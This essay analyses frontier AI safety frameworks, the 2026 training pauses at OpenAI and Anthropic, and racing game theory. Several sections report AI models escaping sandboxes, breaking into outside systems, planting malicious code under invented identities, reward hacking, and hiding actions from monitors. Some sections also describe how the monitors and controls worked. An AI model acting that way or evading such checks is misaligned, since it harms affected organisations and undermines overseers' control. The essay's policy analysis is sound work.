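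Even on that stricter reading, the rule is easier to satisfy than the old one. In 2023 a bad test result could keep the halt in place, but since 2025 the halt has ended when OpenAI judges its safeguards good enough. However, OpenAI considered the old test flawed. The newer framework also deals more fully with the danger that a model will act against its developer during internal use, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this treatment "much better" than before.

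OpenAI did not write the Critical standard in 2025. The framework's example safeguards and security controls cover only High, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. It had not done so when Astra approached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the company said Astra might be Critical, described the update as still to come. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the plan the same day.

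On 1 September, OpenAI said that the safeguards for a model like Astra had to prevent malicious users from carrying out serious attacks, and to detect and contain harmful actions that the model took by itself. In the same announcement, the company concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, so outsiders had little opportunity to argue about the standard before OpenAI applied it.

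OpenAI's 2025 framework also doesn't define "development", so it is unclear whether a halt covers small experiments, training a successor or only further work on the same model. In 2023 OpenAI had defined the term as all activities that enhance the technology. When OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026, it held back its largest planned run and continued smaller ones.

### Stopping work and paying to continue

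A threshold can require a company to stop work outright, however much it spends on safety, or it can let the company continue once the required safeguards are in place. Those safeguards may take money, computing and time. OpenAI's halting rule is of the second kind in both its 2023 and current versions, because the halt ends when the safeguards are good enough. The important difference is whether the requirements could turn out to be more than the company can meet.

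An imaginary company expects to earn $5 billion from a model. The safeguards cost $400 million and take ten weeks, and each week of delay costs another $100 million, for a total of $1.4 billion. The company pays and continues. It would abandon the model only if the total rose above $5 billion or if no safeguard could meet the standard.

OpenAI's 2023 rule could have produced that last outcome, because a model might have continued to rate Critical whatever safeguards the company added. A company that writes the standard after seeing the model is unlikely to write one it cannot meet. The price also matters less to a company as its models become more valuable. A company expecting $50 billion from a model would pay $1.4 billion without much hesitation, and the most dangerous models may well be the most profitable.

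Spending on safeguards can still provide real protection. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models it monitors. The company accepted this large, continuing expense along with delays to its research.

Meta's clause comes closest to an outright stop, because the company promised to end development if it could not mitigate a critical risk. But Meta decides whether mitigation is possible, and it defined its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model with the same ability, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the catastrophe.

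### Competitor clauses

OpenAI explicitly allows itself to lower its requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the other developer and share information to support its claim that it is more protective.

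These conditions are demanding, but another part of the framework could let OpenAI avoid them. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's poorly protected model could therefore lead the group to judge OpenAI's safeguards sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. OpenAI does not have to announce that this consideration affected the outcome.

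Google also considers competitors' models in its ordinary release decisions. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar models are already public and have few safeguards. This makes some sense, because an attacker whom Google refuses could use one of those models instead. But Google is assuming that attackers can switch easily and that the other models are equally useful to them.

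If many companies reason this way, the least careful one can set the standard for all. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100 and OpenAI's score 90. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with safeguards at 50, OpenAI could drop to 51 and still meet the requirement to remain more protective. The only other check would be OpenAI's own judgment of whether overall risk had meaningfully increased. A third company could then cite both models when deciding how much protection its own needed.

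*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could lead to this kind of collective weakening.

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy also made allowance for competitors not following similar rules. Sources disagree on how much this qualified its promise to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which the company's safety levels "implicitly" required the pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author had pushed for the 2026 rewrite, argues that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It accepts that people easily got the impression of a binding promise to pause even if no other developer did, and says Anthropic was responsible for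 that impression.

A critic replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old text was clearly presented as unconditional, and that Anthropic could have said so if it meant to promise a pause only when others made equivalent promises. Both sides have a point, because Anthropic had reserved the right to change the promise, but the policy in force did promise a pause. Since February 2026, the competitor condition has worked the other way round, and some of Anthropic's commitments take effect only if it is confident that other developers are keeping to the same standard.

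### The meaning of "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI's promises about release and Critical development both depend on the phrase "sufficiently minimize". In its April 2025 announcement, the company wrote that the new framework had stronger requirements for what the phrase meant. Under the framework, staff identify the ways a harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, decide how to measure whether the safeguards work, and set a level of effectiveness that they must reach. OpenAI does not specify that level in the framework, and it describes its list of possible safeguards as illustrative. According to the critical commentary on the 2025 version, the framework "isn't much of a commitment" without a stated level of assurance.

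Astra shows why the missing level matters. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody can tell from the framework whether 91.5% is a pass. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

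1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Neither figure is the chance of a successful attack, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers, account checks and monitoring. OpenAI may well have been right that all its protections together were good enough, but an outsider who disagreed could not point to a requirement it had missed.

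Google's "acceptable level" of risk is just as open to interpretation. The company adds that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", so it can count a safeguard's harm to innovation as a reason not to require it.

### Use inside the company

Most of the safeguards developers promise apply only to release, but a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has access to it. Employees could misuse it, and a model with access to the company's computers could damage those computers or attack others.

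Google requires safeguards against misuse of its models for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation only before it deploys them externally. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to prevent misuse by its own employees. For models past its thresholds for AI research or stealth, it also requires safeguards before "high-risk" internal use, which it does not define.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" internal deployment of a model rated High for cyberattack. For a model rated High in AI self-improvement, its specific guidance includes only security controls. This gap is strange because a model that speeds up AI research would do much of that work inside OpenAI. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

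OpenAI now does more than its framework requires. Since 7 August 2026 it has monitored all internal and external use of Astra in which the model has access to tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes isolated environments for research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment. A company can withdraw a practice more easily than a written commitment, but the change shows that stronger internal controls are feasible.

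Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and troubling behaviour by employees or models. It recommends more for the industry as a whole, but does not commit to meeting those recommendations alone. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic thinks developers should have controls strong enough to stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on internal use.

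### The power to amend

All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had provisions for updating them, but only eight had conditions for halting development. In an ordinary contract, a clause that let one side rewrite its own obligations at any time would greatly weaken the other promises. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions since May 2024.

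Many of these changes were improvements or corrections, such as the one that gave Anthropic's trust the power to request outside reviews. The weakness is in the timing, because OpenAI's framework has no waiting period before a change takes effect and does not prevent the company from applying a new rule to a model it is already testing. OpenAI also gives itself 30 days after updating its legal compliance document to explain important changes.

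A company could keep the power to amend its rules but give up the most dangerous use of that power. For example, it could announce changes three months ahead and judge each model by the rules in force when its training began. An emergency exception could let it tighten the rules immediately. The company could do all this without predicting what future models will be able to do.

### A scoring of twelve frameworks

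Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI measured how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and respond to risks, and how they govern that process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the researchers published a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

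Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore came from omitting measures that at least one competitor had already promised.

Under this standard, a developer should commit to pausing development or deployment whenever it cannot provide the required level of protection. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like a pause. The researchers also found it unclear who had the final say or a veto. They concluded that the frameworks were better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

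Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and assessed whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Scoring also takes judgment. The criteria came from a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, and a company might reasonably reject some of them. Anthropic's score predates the 2026 rewrite of its policy. But the finding about pauses depends less on the scoring than the percentages do, because anyone can check whether a company wrote "will" or "may".

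### The case for flexible wording

The companies' main defence is that nobody can specify the right safeguards for abilities that do not exist yet. Google says it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate beyond the current frontier, and Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific details of future tests or safeguards. A precise rule written too early could require useless work or miss the real danger.

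This is a good argument for leaving the choice of safeguards open, but a weaker one for leaving the required result open. A company could promise, for example, that a team of outside experts with 500 hours and no special access would fail to get a working attack from the model, and let its engineers decide how to meet that standard. If the number proved wrong, the company would have to change it publicly.

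Uncertainty about the technology also does not explain why the rules on decision-making are so loose. A company does not need to understand future models to name who can order a halt, to require an internal audit or to give notice of an amendment. If technical uncertainty were the main cause of vagueness, governance should score much better than risk analysis, but in the study by Stelling and colleagues the median was 20% for governance and 17% for risk analysis. A company that combined the best existing governance practices would have scored 75%, which suggests that most companies could have promised far more. Scores in different categories are not strictly comparable, but the 55-point gap in governance is hard to attribute to immature science.

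Google also argues that some safeguards do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them. This is most convincing for expensive security measures at a company whose competitors leave similar models exposed. A company can still state precisely what it will do alone and what it will do only if others join, so the argument does not justify vagueness. Anthropic's policy now separates the two kinds of commitment.

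Clear wording lets outsiders see when a company abandons a commitment, but it does not determine whether the company acts responsibly. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development under a loosely worded rule, while Anthropic withdrew a much clearer promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* could report that withdrawal in one sentence. OpenAI, however, could gradually accept more risk under the words "sufficiently minimize" without changing the text.

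## The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training for safety reasons in the summer of 2026. Models from both companies had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, and OpenAI also could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack. Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety.

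Both companies mainly paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. The model often runs code and uses tools at this stage, so a capable model can cause damage before training ends. A badly designed task can also reward cheating, and the model may carry that habit into other work.

### OpenAI's first pause

| 2026 | What OpenAI did |
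|---|---|
| July, immediately after the Hugging Face break-in | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned run. |
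| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and paused work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. |
| 18 August | Announced the two-week pause and its new monitoring. The largest run remained on hold. |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run. |
| 1 September | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold. |
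| 3 September | Released Astra. |

In these announcements, OpenAI did not give exact dates for the two-week pause. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on products for customers continued, according to Forlini. As of 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move many workloads involving Astra or cyberattacks to more secure environments. It moved its safety and alignment research first.

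The company used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring. It had previously monitored the internal deployments and training runs it considered most dangerous, but not every use of a model with tools. The model that escaped in July had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it, Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

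The new system checks a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. It passes anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting such activity. If the alert concerns a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A model could therefore continue for about an hour after detection before anyone stopped it.

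Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. The figure applies only to those models, so Constantin's description of it as "a fifth of the machine" is an overstatement. If running the monitored models took 30% of OpenAI's computing, an invented figure, monitoring would add 6% to the company's total. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work, without giving an amount. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

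OpenAI wrote that it restarted the largest run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. In August it had said it would first use smaller runs to study how models behaved and check its safeguards, but it did not describe the results of those runs when it announced the restart. The most specific evidence it published on 1 September concerned Astra. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the cyberattack test involved in the July break-in and built simulations in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal to allow an action.

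These results are better evidence for releasing Astra than for restarting the run, which was meant to train future versions of the model. Further reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour, so a more capable successor might behave worse. Astra might also have recognised the simulations as tests.

### A second pause in September

OpenAI paused again within about a month of the restart, after an internal research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

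The incident suggests that the August improvements were incomplete. OpenAI said at the time that it was designing its network controls so that no single compromised workload or service could reach the internet by itself. A configuration error still let a model through, though OpenAI said it contained the incident.

This time, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the internet and tested its containment more directly by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes agents escaping from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers meant to confine them), finding new routes to the internet and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

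The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed before training resumed. One was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

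This is stronger evidence for resuming than OpenAI gave in August, because the company had attacked the barriers it was relying on. But the agents may have missed some flaws, and a more capable model might find them.

In November, OpenAI described controls that act much faster than the 30-minute alerts. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction.

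### Anthropic's pause

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Two sets of incidents had led to it. On 30 July, the company had reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from an outside company's test environment, which should have had no internet connection but had been misconfigured. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all these tests, Anthropic's models were running without their usual cyberattack safeguards so that evaluators could measure their full ability.

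The institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test.

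Anthropic paused outside parties' cyberattack tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. For "several weeks", it also paused training of those models in the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of training tasks with their tools and scoring. Some reports overstated the training pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had paused training of unreleased models, but Anthropic described a pause only in certain environments.

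Before restarting its own cyberattack tests, Anthropic built a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest tests to better isolated systems and searched the records of recent tests. It found no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach outside systems. Models had exploited several configuration errors but had not compromised anything outside.

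Outside testers had to accept new rules before they could resume. They must verify that a test environment has no internet connection unless the test needs one, and first have the model try to break out under close supervision. They must also check that each task can be solved, because models often look for other routes when a task is impossible. They must tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say that it has no access. In the July incidents, Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, which may have led them to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

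The company built a similar classifier for training, adapted so that the model would not learn to evade it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments still needed human review, and others needed an improved classifier.

Anthropic suspected that flaws in its training tasks had contributed to the incidents. It tested this by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems to complete a task. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment shows that such tasks can cause this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic does not think they were the only cause of the incidents.

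The company had already slowed parts of its training twice that year. In February it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was adding notes to an imaginary reviewer and excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after they were repaired.

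Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The company has not said how much this work or the training pause cost. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September, the day after it disclosed the pause.

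### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can also slow the spread of a model without pausing training. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to a group of technology and security companies, called Project Glasswing, to find and fix software flaws. The UK AI Security Institute confirmed that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks. In its commentary *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, the law firm CMS says publicity may have been part of the motive but considers it dangerous to dismiss the warning.

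No written capability threshold seems to have required the restriction. Anthropic was worried about cyberattacks, for which its policy has no threshold, and CMS says the company "opted" not to release the model publicly.

The policy required Anthropic to publish information about the model's risks, but there was a dispute over when. An analysis on the website gentic.news argued that Anthropic should have published its discussion of the risks when the first partners received access, several weeks before it gave the model to 40 more organisations on 7 April. That argument depends on counting access for a few selected companies as a public deployment. Anthropic had an obvious practical reason to treat limited access differently, but the dispute shows that a restricted release can make it unclear when a company's obligations begin.

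Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with cyberattack safeguards that many users found too broad. It had worked with the US government, the UK institute and others before the launch. The US government then came to believe it had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

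### What triggered the pauses

Only the restrictions on Astra followed from a capability threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes them as required by the company's framework, but OpenAI acted before the framework obliged it to. Its promise to halt development applies to a model that has reached Critical, and on 7 August OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out that Astra had done so.

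OpenAI also paused only partly, continuing the Astra work that met its new security requirements. It declared the model Critical only once it considered the safeguards sufficient for release, so its rule to halt development never took effect. The rule may have worked, since the company prepared in time, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would stop completely if it had no safeguards ready.

The July break-in led to the two-week pause. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, but wrote in September that it had paused training after the incident to strengthen its systems. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, a level at which its framework does not require a halt. A different incident caused the September pause.

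Anthropic's August pause also followed incidents, which no threshold in its policy covered. The company told Axios that it had wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Most of these decisions were based on how models had behaved or on a failure of containment, rather than on a finding about what the models could do. A company that paused only when a model passed a capability threshold would have continued training after the Hugging Face break-in. Such a company could add incidents to its written triggers, for example by promising to stop the training runs involved whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. OpenAI has partly done this with a rule that staff should pause work when they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, but the rule covers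 individual workloads and is not part of the 2025 framework.

### Who decided to resume, and by what standard

Both companies decided for themselves when to resume training. Neither OpenAI, which restarted on 28 August, nor Anthropic named the people who approved the decision. There was also a dispute over who was assessing the risks at OpenAI. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

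Neither company published a standard in advance that its training had to meet before resuming. OpenAI described new requirements for isolation and monitoring, but gave no test result or failure rate that would have kept the largest run on hold. Anthropic used more concrete conditions for some environments, such as human review, but the public cannot see what that review has to establish. Anthropic also found that its own reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

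On 28 September, a month after restarting its largest run, OpenAI proposed a more demanding procedure in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to turn the practices into rules.

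OpenAI announced a revised Preparedness Framework in August but does not appear to have published it, and the April 2025 version seems to still be in force. The company has paused and resumed training twice, and released its first Critical model, apparently without publishing the rewritten rules it said such models needed.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic planned a similar review with METR. But neither company reported that an outside group had confirmed its new safeguards before training resumed in August.

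METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they announced finding several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. BNN Bloomberg reports that, three weeks after training resumed for the second time, the two groups had not verified the repairs.

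### Voluntary slowing and its critics

Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a sign that voluntary slowdowns work. Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, asked on X whether they were a "success story" for "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees calling for ways to slow development. He added that companies should act before the next loss of control. The letter cannot have prompted OpenAI's first response, because the company stopped research workloads immediately after the break-in, before the letter came out.

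The better argument for voluntary action is that both companies acted faster than a regulator probably could have, in circumstances their written thresholds did not cover. They accepted delays, moved staff away from products and found real flaws. A strict rule written in 2023 might have required a halt for the wrong reason and missed the incidents of 2026.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the changes a good first step. He told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". A reader of the two companies' policies could have predicted some slowdown for Astra, but not the other training pauses or when they would end. Where no rule required a pause, the companies could have continued training.

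Outsiders also cannot easily verify how much the companies slowed down. A company that pauses one kind of training can use the idle computers for another, so a pause of "two weeks" or "several weeks" may have slowed it a lot or a little. To tell which, outsiders would need to know when each pause began and ended, what share of the company's computing it affected, and what ran on those computers in the meantime. Neither company published all of this.

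Adler also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing. Anthropic's classifier already blocked dangerous actions before they ran, while OpenAI's August system mainly alerted people afterwards. OpenAI later decided to train its frontier models without internet access, which answers part of his criticism, but it took another incident to prompt that decision.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted governments to stop the development of superhuman autonomous systems. He told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*) that keeping people in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". OpenAI and Anthropic reject his call for a halt but accept that companies acting alone are not enough. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development. In *Democratic governance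 of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI proposed combining joint action by the leading developers with government measures that change their incentives.

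## Why a developer may not keep a promise to pause alone

A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit of the lower risk. Its competitors can use the time to win its customers and improve their own models. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, yet still do better by continuing, whatever the others choose. Economists call this a collective action problem.

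Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to hopes for AI. American companies and policymakers also feared that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, quoted in Fortune (2026), thought its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first". He wrote that they believed no competitor would act as responsibly as they would.

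### A payoff table for two developers

In an invented example, two equally capable developers each decide whether to slow down and add safeguards. Each earns $10 billion if both make the same choice. If only one slows down, it loses $6 billion of business to the other. Each developer that continues raises the chance of a disaster by five percentage points. The disaster would cost each company $40 billion, so every decision to continue adds $2 billion to each company's expected losses.

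The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A continues | 14, 2 | 6, 6 |

Developers A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B slows down, A gets $14 billion by continuing and $10 billion by slowing down. If B continues, A gets $6 billion by continuing and $2 billion by slowing down. A gets $4 billion more by continuing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore continue and get $6 billion each, although each would have got $10 billion if both had slowed down.

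The $4 billion is the business at stake minus the company's own expected loss from the risk it adds:

6 − 0.05 × 40 = 4

Pausing alone becomes the better choice when this figure falls below zero. If A has such a clear lead that B could take only $1 billion of its business during the pause, the result is 1 − 2 = −1, and A should pause whatever B does. If a larger disaster would cost each company $160 billion, the result is 6 − 8 = −2. If a court would also hold a developer liable for another $100 billion when its own model causes a disaster, continuing costs it a further $5 billion on average, more than the $4 billion it would otherwise gain.

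Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led Anthropic's rewrite, doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the AI industry. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. In the example, a developer that sees no danger would leave out the expected losses and assign the same value, 10, to both companies slowing down and to both continuing. It would therefore gain nothing from an agreement. Assurances that A will keep its word would not persuade such a company, but evidence of danger might.

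### Racing models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI wins. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that its AI will not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe victory is worth 1 to the winner. The value of another team's safe victory depends on "enmity", which ranges from 0, where losing is as good as winning, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

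When two teams know each other's ability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way would be worth no more than letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the leader were any more careful, the other team would gain by reducing its own safety to get ahead. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, the leader could choose complete safety.

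Armstrong and his co-authors found that more teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger. The danger also grows in their model as teams learn more about each other's abilities, partly because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble. Safety frameworks may therefore add to the danger when they encourage companies to publish how capable their AI systems are. But the model assumes a single race with one winner, and leaves out the possibility that published test results might persuade competitors or governments to be more careful.

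In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) modelled developers that copy whichever strategy succeeds. If a developer can gain a dominant position quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win. In a longer race, they face the risk of setbacks and punishment for longer. Han and colleagues found that private and public interests conflict only under some conditions, and warned that regulating in every case could do harm.

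*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make cooperation more likely. Four correspond to changes in the payoff table: raising the 10 that each developer gets when both slow down, raising the 2 for slowing down alone, lowering the 14 for continuing alone, and lowering the 6 that each gets when both continue. The fifth is trust, which is not enough on its own in this example because A gains by continuing even if it is certain that B will slow down. If the 14 fell to 9, A would want to slow down whenever it expected B to do so, and a believable promise from B could change A's decision.

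### How Anthropic replaced its promise

In version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, Anthropic wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It argued that responsible developers would then lose their ability to do safety research and the world could become less safe. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

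The new policy separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The two differed most for AI that could automate research. Anthropic recommended that every developer of such a system make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using it or stealing its weights. Meeting that standard would probably require roughly Security Level 4 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For itself, Anthropic promised ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own AI development and public reports on the results, but not that level of security.

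Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals. One was to develop internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws. Another was to propose laws that become stricter as the risk increases. Anthropic described these as public goals on which it would grade itself, rather than hard commitments. It said it would try not to weaken a goal merely because it could not meet it.

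Anthropic also added Risk Reports, in which it promised to say when its models posed a significant risk, even if they added little to the total risk because of competitors' models. If it used that small addition to justify going ahead, it also had to describe how its safeguards compared with competitors', what benefits it expected, and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

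Version 3.0 still contained promises to delay development and release, but they depended on the competition. They applied to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant models that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. |
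| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can. |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay. |
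| A close competitor has weak safeguards. | No promise to delay. |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that Anthropic did not list the last situation, which he called the most likely one. He presumed that in that situation Anthropic would continue as long as it thought its safeguards were sufficiently better than the competitor's.

Anthropic's promise to pause when it has a clear lead covers a case in which pausing may already be in its interest, because competitors could take little business from it. Its promise to pause when the rest of the industry is also being careful requires more of the company, which could otherwise profit by continuing while the others held back. But Anthropic would need strong evidence about every relevant competitor and its unreleased models, so one secretive company could keep this promise from taking effect. Anthropic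 warned that in many cases it would not have enough information.

### Anthropic's reasons and Karnofsky's

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change in its announcement. It had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would produce agreement about the danger, but the tests often left the danger unclear. Governments had moved slowly and were prioritizing economic growth and competitiveness. The strongest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had described its highest security standard, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

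The company could have kept its promise by defining the future safety levels loosely enough to meet easily. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

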